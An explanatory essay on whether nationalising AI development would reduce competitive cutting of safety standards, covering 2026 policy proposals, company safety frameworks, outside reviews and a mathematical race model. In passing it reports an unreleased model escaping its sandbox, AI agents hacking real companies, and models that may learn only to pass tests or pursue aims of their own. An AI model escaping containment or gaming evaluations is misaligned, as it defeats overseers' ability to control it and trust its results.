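# Would nationalising AI development reduce a race to the bottom in safety standards?

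## What does nationalising AI mean, and why is it proposed as a safety measure?

Nationalising artificial intelligence (AI) means putting AI development under a government's ownership or direct control. Private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, now do most of the leading work, and they compete for customers, investors and researchers. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI want governments to take over this work. They argue that competing firms cut corners on safety, and that a single public project would have no domestic rival pushing it to rush. Critics reply that other countries would start their own projects, and that the race would then be between states instead of firms.

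A frontier developer is a company or agency that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Several today say they are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. People who propose nationalisation are mostly concerned with AGI, because it could shift the balance of military and economic power and its builders might be unable to recover if they lost control of it.

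A race to the bottom occurs when competitors each lower their safety standards because they would fall behind if they kept them. Suppose two companies each plan to test a new model for eight weeks before release. One cuts its testing to two weeks, reaches the market first and wins customers. The other can keep its eight weeks and lose more customers, or cut its testing too. If it cuts, neither company has an advantage, and each has released a model it knows less about. Both might prefer that everyone test for eight weeks, but neither can make that happen alone.

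Developers can cut other corners too. A company can release a model a month before it publishes the safety report, which sets out what its tests found. A company that promised to halt development until certain protections were ready may withdraw the promise when a competitor that never made one draws close. Ending the rivalry can only prevent the cuts to safety work that rivalry causes, though. Managers sometimes drop a test because it taught them nothing, or because they are careless, and they would do so even without competitors.

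A race to the bottom requires competitors who are free to lower their standards. Regulators try to restrict that freedom, while advocates of nationalisation want to end the competition itself. The main question about any form of state control is therefore whether firms would still compete under it.

### Degrees of state control

The lightest form is regulation, including licensing, under which a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model. The United States had something close to this in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Licensed firms still compete on price, capability and how quickly they get licensed, but a rule that binds them all equally can stop the race to the bottom, provided that officials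 can tell whether a firm has met it.

A government can also buy or accept a minority stake, as the US government did in August 2025 when it took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. A small stake in every company does not end the rivalry between them. If the state holds 5% of each of four developers, the other 95% of each still belongs to people who profit when their firm beats the other three, and those people choose the managers. The state then has little reason to care which firm wins, but it gains a reason to want the whole industry to grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. A government that decides whether a model is safe enough to release would then also own part of the company that wants to release it. On safety grounds alone, a small stake could be slightly worse than none, though the temptation to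 approve an unsafe model may be weak, since $60 billion is under 1% of annual federal spending.

Soft nationalisation is close government control of AI companies that stay privately owned. Officials could exercise this control in many ways. They could station inspectors permanently inside a laboratory, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at American nuclear power plants. They could vet customers or require approval before any large training run, the long computation that produces a model. They could also appoint directors and executives, as the government did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. Whether firms still race depends on which measures the government uses. Resident inspectors would leave the rivalry unchanged, whereas an agency that must approve every large training run could suspend the race by making all the firms wait, without merging them. Confusingly,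 Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) applies "soft" nationalisation to equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, which may give the state hardly any control.

A national project goes further: each country has a single AI development effort, run or directed by its government. It could be set up as a consortium, in which companies keep their shareholders but pool their chips, researchers and unreleased models under government direction. This ends the rivalry over building the frontier model, provided that every frontier developer joins and the law stops newcomers from starting outside the consortium. Even then, members might compete to sell products based on the shared model, which could bring back some of the haste.

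In a full takeover, the government owns the developers. The same conditions apply, since a state that takes over one company and leaves four others alone has only added a public competitor to the race. Full takeover is also the hardest option to carry out. The AI laboratories at Google and Meta are part of far larger businesses, each worth more than a trillion dollars, and someone would have to decide which parts belong to the laboratory and which to the search engine or social network.

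### Where the proposal came from

People who worried about AI risk argued over nationalisation on internet forums before the idea reached Washington. One proposal was roughly that the US government should ban private companies from working on very large models, set up an agency to build safe AGI, and hire the researchers who lost their jobs, so that everyone would be on one team. A sceptic replied that the US government's most prominent message about AI was that it wanted to stay ahead of China, and expected nationalisation to increase racing between nations more than it reduced racing between companies. The proposer had the opposite intuition, arguing that a government could invite talented people from every country and commit publicly to what it would do with AGI, and that officials neglected the risks more out of ignorance than indifference. Neither had much evidence, and people still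 disagree along the same lines.

The idea reached a much larger audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that between late 2026 and 2028 the US government would start "The Project", modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built at record speed. He offered this chiefly as a prediction of what would happen whether people liked it or not, based on military competition with China and the need to keep AGI secrets from Chinese spies. He also argued that a comfortable American lead over the next competitor would allow time to make the systems safe.

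Critics of the forecast doubted that military importance leads to state ownership. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, but no government ran a Manhattan Project to develop it. Armed forces bought electricity like everybody else, and kept secret only the last few steps that turned ordinary industrial goods into weapons. On this view, nuclear weapons are the exception among military technologies, and AI will be an input to thousands of products, most of them civilian. Aschenbrenner's defenders answered that AGI, unlike electricity, has a bottleneck. It needs enormous numbers of advanced chips in very large data centres, which a state can watch and control much as it controls uranium enrichment. The defenders have a point that this makes a government takeover feasible, but it does not mean that a government would want one.

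In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a Manhattan Project-like programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission's aim was to win the race, whereas people on the forums had proposed a national project as a way to stop it.

People can therefore support a national AI project for security or for safety and want it run in opposite ways. Those concerned with national security will value secrecy and speed, and will judge the project by whether it stays ahead of China. A project meant to improve safety has to be able to slow down, and its leaders must have little reason to hurry. Others want to share the wealth that AI may bring, which doesn't require a national project. Public shares in AI companies or a tax could satisfy them, even if the companies raced as hard as before.

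### The debate of 2026

The public debate in 2026 has mainly been about wealth. In April, OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a public wealth fund, an investment pool whose returns could go to American households. Early in June, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, called for something much bigger, and within days President Donald Trump confirmed that his administration was considering stakes in AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Trump described an arrangement in which the public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies" and said that he and Sanders were not that far apart on the economics.

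Sanders introduced his bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a public fund. Fortune (2026) gives the threshold as $200 million in annual sales, which many firms nowhere near the frontier would probably meet. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of the country's roughly 340 million people.

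Senator Sanders's reasons are mostly about ownership and democracy. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share in the proceeds, and that a handful of billionaires should not decide its future. He also mentions the fear that AI smarter than humans could come to act independently, with catastrophic results, and when he announced the bill, he said the public must be able to slow AI down.

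The bill has more to offer on safety than its emphasis on wealth suggests. Sanders wants the government to have equal representation on each company's board. The companies would remain separate and could keep competing, but the same public owner would hold half the votes in all of them. Under ordinary majority rule, that is enough to block a decision but not to pass one. If the commission blocked hasty releases at every large American developer at once, each would have much less reason to hurry. The dividend could make the commission reluctant to do this. Slower companies would probably be worth less, at least for a while, which would reduce every household's payment. Sanders's office points out that the government would bear no losses if share prices fell, which is fair, since it would have paid nothing for the shares. But the payments would still shrink, and the commission would answer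 to politicians whose voters receive them.

OpenAI's own offer is a tenth of that size. At the start of July the *Financial Times* reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. OpenAI would donate the shares, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), which values the company at $852 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants every leading American developer to give the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays the state's residents a yearly dividend from oil. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. It is unclear whether the other developers would join. The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic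 have not discussed the government taking a stake* (2026) attributes the statement in its title to an unnamed source, and Anthropic declined to comment. The plan would not change the race, for the same reason that other small stakes would not.

Trump has since said he would not nationalise the frontier laboratories. When asked in the same interview, on 28 September, why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he answered "I might. Maybe I could do that", as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In the transcript in TIME (2026), he said that regulation can put companies out of business, and that America is "winning against the world by a lot" and should keep winning. If a president with these views did take control of AI development, he would have little wish to slow it. Semafor judged that stakes in AI companies would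 likely never materialise, but that the export controls the administration had placed on Anthropic could become a step towards them. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, found that progressives were still considering how they might use government stakes in private companies for their own goals, with an eye on 2028. A public stake outlasts the administration that acquires it, so its effect on safety could change with an election.

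Others expect the state to go further, or want it to. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, warned fellow executives in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the laboratories (Fortune, 2026). In the autumn, the journalist Spencer Ackerman made the case for nationalisation in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and wants the government to seize the companies and pay their owners nothing. That would be expropriation, in which a government seizes property, or strips it of its value, without fair payment. Safety is part of Ackerman's argument, and he cites an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. But he directs his anger at who owns the technology, and treats the matter as one of sovereignty.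 As the legal instrument, he names the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president make companies put government orders first. The Act looks too weak for this purpose, because Congress let its powers to requisition property lapse in 1953, and the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

Thierer opposes the whole range, from Ackerman's confiscation to OpenAI's donated shares. He argues that markets are a process of discovery in which firms try rival ideas, most of which fail. Officials who co-owned AI companies would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue, and given the history of state control over communications technologies, he has no confidence that they would choose well. This is a serious objection to nationalisation as economic policy, but it only partly answers the safety argument, because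 competition can improve products while also shortening testing. Thierer would deal with the dangers through generally applicable regulation, which someone who fears a race to the bottom could accept if the rules remained effective while firms competed.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), proposes an alternative to nationalisation. He would leave AGI to regulated companies and let people and governments worldwide buy their shares, so that foreign powers have less reason to race or to sabotage. The choice between the two approaches depends on where the pressure to lower safety standards comes from. A national project could relieve the pressure that firms put on one another, but it could worsen the pressure between states. The rest comes from inside the organisation developing the AI, where a deadline, a tight budget or an impatient superior can wear down the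 people responsible for safety even when there is no competitor.

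## Does competition between AI companies lower their safety standards?

The safety case for nationalisation needs evidence that competition itself lowers standards, because ending competition prevents only the cuts to safety that competition causes. Some of the most direct evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both state in their safety policies that the standards they set themselves depend partly on what their competitors do.

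### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. If a model crosses the "High" threshold in any of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. If it crosses the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

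The company's April 2025 revision of the framework added a section on what it might do if a rival released such a system without comparable protection. If it rigorously confirmed that this had happened, the company wrote, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

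OpenAI's reason is that the rival would already have made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm. This is sensible up to a point, because refusing to help with a weapon stops fewer attacks if anyone can get the same help from another company's model. But suppose safeguards were scored out of ten, and a rival released a comparable model at three while OpenAI was at eight. OpenAI could drop to four if doing so barely changed the overall risk. Any other developer with the same clause could do likewise, and the least careful company would end up setting the level for everyone. They wouldn't keep undercutting one another, since each has promised to stay above the worst. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. However, the clause only permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards, which is weaker evidence of falling standards than an actual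 reduction would be.

Anthropic dropped one of its safety commitments on 24 February 2026. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

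Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

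Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, depending on its competitors. If it has a model that could replace its research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress, and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay when a close competitor has weak protections, which is when a race to the bottom is most likely, though it says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

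Anthropic's admission is very clear, but fairly narrow. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of what it expected competitors to do. It also says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against misuse for weapons. Competition therefore weakened a commitment about future models, but there is no sign in the policy that it weakened the safeguards on current ones.

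Most of the evidence that companies have actually cut safety work concerns testing time. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The *Financial Times* later reported that some testers had days for work that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The Decoder noted that the 2025 framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

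In the framework, OpenAI explains that it can now release better models more often and so needs automated tests that keep up. A week of automated testing may well find more problems than a month of testing by hand, so the number of days is a poor measure of thoroughness. However, the faster schedule is not independent of competition, since a company with no rivals would have less reason to release models so often.

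### Excuses, costs and changes of mind

Companies also loosen their policies for reasons unrelated to rivals, or at least say they do. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reduced requirements or commitments in the following ways.

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave | Did it name rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic moved its regular comprehensive tests from every three months to every six | Frequent testing left too little time for better methods | No |
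| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk | It did not meet the definition of severe harm | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to lower safeguards after a rival's unsafe release | Its own safeguards would prevent less harm | Yes |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must stop | Theft by a few employees would barely affect the relevant risks | No |
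| February 2026 | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers in front | Yes |

These stated reasons may understate or overstate the role of competition. Anthropic excluded the insiders eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that security standard. The argument about employees may be right, but the timing suggests that the launch date also mattered. On the other hand, a company that finds a promise too burdensome might prefer to blame its competitors, so that it seems reluctant to break it. One leader of the February 2026 revision had argued for it for about a year and thought some old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work, which would have been a reason to change them even if Anthropic had no competitors.

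Hype also makes it harder to tell why a company has weakened its safety policy. The company might have exaggerated how dangerous its future models would be and made promises it never expected to keep, in which case dropping them would be a marketing decision. But if it sincerely overestimated the danger, relaxing its rules as it learned more would be good practice. In both cases, outsiders would see a weaker policy and a statement explaining it.

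To isolate the effect of competition, we would want to compare many similar firms doing the same safety-related job, some with more rivals than others. The few frontier AI developers all compete with one another, so vehicle inspection comes much closer to these conditions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examines private garages in New York State that test cars for exhaust emissions. The state restricts what garages can charge, so they have little room to compete on price, but they can still attract customers by passing cars that ought to fail.

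The researchers analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. After accounting for differences between the vehicles, they found that garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates. These garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which suggests they passed more cars because drivers could easily take their next test at another garage nearby. Garages new to the market used leniency to win business.

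Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, so some other feature of busy areas could account for part of the difference. The evidence about lost customers makes it less likely that such a feature explains all of it. The comparison with AI is quite close in one respect. The driver benefits from a lenient test while other people breathe the fumes, much as a customer gets a powerful model early while people who never use it share the risk of a catastrophe.

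There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect in AI. Developers can compete on price and quality, so lax safety is only one of many ways to win business. A bank will also complain if an AI agent deletes its records, whereas a driver whose car was wrongly passed has no reason to. The study makes it plausible that competition lowers AI companies' standards, but doesn't show by how much.

### The race to the top

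Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but describes his company's strategy as an attempt to start a "race to the top". Anthropic would show that a careful company can succeed commercially, and competitors would then have to match its safety practices to keep customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators.

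Some evidence suggests that companies copy one another in this way. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped it choose which dangers to track. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study for *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which METR, an independent evaluation group, assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Voluntary policies can also become law. GovAI finds that companies' frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, all of which bind competitors that might never have adopted such policies voluntarily.

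Companies have also accepted delays. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company also cited early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's own framework required it to halt development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. So at least one company slowed down during a fierce race, much as its rules required.

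It is hard to know how much the pause set OpenAI back. Astra was out before the end of September, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, lists it among the reasons that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter. Anthropic had also reported slowing part of its training to improve safety, so OpenAI may have lost little ground to its closest competitor. The pause followed a serious accident, whereas a race to the bottom mostly affects precautions that a company takes before anything has gone wrong, when the drawbacks of delay are obvious and the benefits are not.

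Amodei has had to defend the strategy against critics who think Anthropic has lowered safety standards as often as it has raised them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes Amodei's exchange with one critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin's examples include the withdrawn promise to pause and a "frontier compliance framework", which Anthropic wrote to meet legal requirements and which has no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei replied with decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. He conceded that the company had handled some matters badly, but defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility.

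Both lists appear accurate, but counting the items on each does little to answer the question. According to the critics, Anthropic was the first company to write a compliance framework. OpenAI now has a Frontier Governance Framework for similar legal requirements, although it says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Companies can copy a narrower document as easily as a stricter one, so imitation will raise standards only while the company they copy is raising its own.

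Amodei also told Calvin that the strategy is far more effective when the company pursuing it is at the frontier. This is plausible, since competitors have little reason to copy a company that is losing. Yet it gives the safety-minded company a reason to keep up with everyone else, and makes its conduct hard to distinguish from ordinary ambition. Calvin's examples included an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". In Mowshowitz's reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own AI research. He concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in on its own initiative but would slow down only if the whole industry did. If so, the race to the top would not extend to safety measures that would make a company lose its lead.

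### How much outsiders can see

Unless customers, investors or officials can tell whether a company is safer than its competitors, it profits from appearing safer rather than from being safer. Much of what is known about the difference comes from METR, which reviewed Anthropic's work several times in 2026.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or on how it had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would detect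 a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public would have supposed.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions. On 15 October it announced much wider access for METR. According to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, six METR staff received company hardware, desks and almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company gave up its veto over their risk analysis.

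More access did not make everything public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes what METR's team learned about AI-driven research. Anthropic let the team state its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition directly reduced openness here, whatever the company's motives. Withholding research methods protects Anthropic's lead, but it also avoids speeding up a race that Anthropic says is moving too fast. Readers can't check which consideration mattered more, or whether the redacted evidence supports the team's conclusions.

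In a companion review (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to define, so the disagreement does not show that anyone has cut corners. But when a threshold is unclear, a company under pressure could choose the convenient interpretation in good faith.

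Reviewers do sometimes change what a company publishes. When METR examined Anthropic's February report, it found the case on automated research inadequately supported, and by May it expected the company to revise the public version. But even with full access, reviewers may be unable to establish whether a model is safe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on a test of good behaviour may have learned only to pass the test.

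### Would common rules be enough?

If the problem is that a careful company falls behind, a law could require every company to take the same care. If the law made both companies in the earlier example test for eight weeks, neither would lose customers by waiting, and the government wouldn't have to buy or merge the companies.

Fortune reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and judged their safety arguments. These positions suggest that at least some people in the industry believe competition affects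 companies' safety standards.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that there is a race to the bottom but does not trust him to end it. He points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead and about to sell shares to the public. A leading company may benefit from rules that keep its competitors from catching up. A leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress lends some support to this concern. Calvin granted that the bill contained good provisions, but objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Even if companies can no longer compete by cutting their own safety tests, they can still lobby the government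 to require weaker tests.

Existing American laws fall far short of a compulsory eight weeks. California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their test results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators. Disclosure makes it more embarrassing to lower a standard, but a company can publish a weak framework and comply with it. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), from the lawmakers behind three state laws, described recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked real companies as a "warning shot". The White House accord that six companies have joined adds outside auditors, but its commitments are voluntary.

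The New York garages also suggest that stricter rules may not be enough. All the garages had to apply the same emissions standard, and passing a car that should have failed was illegal. Competition still made them more lenient, because drivers could choose their inspector and the state did not catch every false pass. AI evaluators could face the same pressure if developers choose and pay them, since an evaluator known for reporting problems might get less work. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. It rules out reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, and says reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. A regulator that assigned evaluators and paid them from a common levy would remove more of the temptation to be lenient.

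Rules will also work better on some parts of safety than on others. An official can check fairly easily whether a company waited eight weeks, reported an incident or kept a training run below a set size, but it is much harder to check whether the company spent those eight weeks searching thoroughly for problems. If the law covers only released models, companies may save time by relaxing the rules for models they use internally, and an internal model that conducts research could do a great deal of harm before any customer sees it. A common rule is therefore most likely to stop the race to the bottom if it is crude enough to check easily and covers development as well as release, although it will needlessly delay some models that were already safe.

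A government that owned every American AI developer would still lack the tests needed to decide whether a model was safe enough to use, because the science is immature. However, it could see everything the companies now hide from one another, and its researchers could share safety discoveries without helping a competitor. A regulator could get the same access while the companies stayed private if it had inspectors inside each one and a legal right to see unredacted evidence. Sharing discoveries is harder to achieve by regulation, because a company that must share them with competitors has less reason to pay for the research.

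## What do models of technology races predict if firms merge into national projects?

Merging each country's AI companies into a national project would leave fewer competitors, but the remaining ones might mind losing much more, since a government that comes second may fear for its country's security, whereas a company loses customers. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races to develop a dangerous technology, which can help show whether having fewer competitors makes up for greater hostility between them. Nobody has measured hostility on the scales these models use, so the probabilities below are useful mainly for comparing one kind of race with another, not as forecasts.

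### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3, so it would lose to a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.4.

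The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference because the losers never finish their AIs. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmity above 1, at which a team would rather have a disaster than see a rival succeed.

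The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by cutting corners. Abandoning every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score. If µ is 10, teams usually differ in capability by more than that, so cutting corners rarely changes the winner. If µ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on which team takes the fewest precautions. The risk of disaster therefore falls as µ rises. The examples below set µ at 1, which makes the race fairly dangerous, because a team that abandons all its precautions gains as much as the full difference between the least and most capable teams possible.

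The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. It suggests that teams might reach this equilibrium gradually through a race to the bottom, in which each team lowers its safety a little whenever the others do.

### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader wants to be careful, because it gains nothing from winning if its AI then causes a disaster. But the more careful it is, the more easily the runner-up can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The leader therefore looks for the highest safety level at which the runner-up would still rather lose than take the risks needed to win.

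If the runner-up accepts defeat, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up can expect s(1 − e). If it wants to win instead, it has to make up the leader's head start, L, by choosing a safety level just below s − L. Its own AI would then succeed with about that probability, so it can expect about s − L. It will accept defeat if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − L, which simplifies to s ≤ L/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if its lead is larger than enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4. The runner-up then expects 0.2 whether it accepts defeat (0.4 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.5, the runner-up would overtake, because overtaking would be worth 0.3 and accepting defeat 0.25.

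Halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead does, at least until the leader is completely safe. Under Bostrom's later proposal for open investment, foreign shareholders are supposed to reduce enmity.

### Five firms or two national projects

In the model, when teams know everyone's capability, adding more teams always makes a disaster more likely, because the best two tend to be closer together. If capabilities are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 (µ = 1) and there are n teams, the average lead is 1/(n + 1). "Racing to the Precipice" therefore recommends encouraging groups to merge, and it lists joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. Merging the firms within each country would reduce the number of teams, but could increase enmity between those that remain.

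Suppose five firms have an enmity of 0.4 towards one another. Their average lead is 1/6, which gives a safety level of 0.42. If they merge into two national projects, the average lead becomes 1/3. If enmity rose to 0.6, safety would improve to 0.56, but if it rose to 1, safety would fall to 0.33. Because the merger doubles the average lead, it improves safety only if enmity less than doubles.

These figures assume that the lead is exactly average. The actual lead could be larger or smaller, and any part of it that exceeds enmity adds no safety, because safety can't go above 1. The paper's full formula averages over every possible lead, and gives 0.40 for the five firms and 0.52 or 0.33 for the two projects. The merger then breaks even at an enmity of about 0.84, still roughly double.

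If only one country merges its firms, a smaller rise in enmity is enough to cancel the benefit. For example, if three of the five firms are American and merge into one project while the two Chinese firms stay separate, three competitors remain. Their average lead is 1/4, one and a half times what it was with five, so the merger stops helping once enmity has risen by about half.

The result also depends on what the teams know about one another. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases, and their formulas give the following chances of avoiding a disaster in the same example.

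| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Five firms, e = 0.4 | Two projects, e = 0.6 | Two projects, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1/(ne) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Only its own capability | c/(ne − e + 1) | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Everyone's capability | L/e | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because no team then has reason to think that a small cut in safety would decide the outcome. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is, because a weak team is unlikely to win any other way.

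In that middle case, more teams can reduce the risk if capability matters enough. With enmity at 0.5 and µ, the importance of capability, at 1, the probability of disaster is 56% with two teams and 72% with five. With µ at 5, it is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only a weak winner takes risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. Merging five teams into two would then slightly increase the risk, even if enmity stayed the same.

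Nationalisation could also make AI development more secretive. Aschenbrenner expected the American project to move to a secure location. If the five firms know one another's capabilities but the two national projects know only their own, safety rises from 0.40 to 0.42 at an enmity of 0.6, so secrecy would cancel most of the benefit of merging.

### Which rival sets the pace

In the model, every pair of teams has the same enmity, but an American company probably minds losing to another American company less than a Chinese company does. With unequal enmity, the leader has to deter each rival separately. The highest safety level that still deters a given rival is the leader's lead over that rival divided by the rival's enmity towards the leader. To deter all its rivals, the leader can go no higher than the lowest of these levels.

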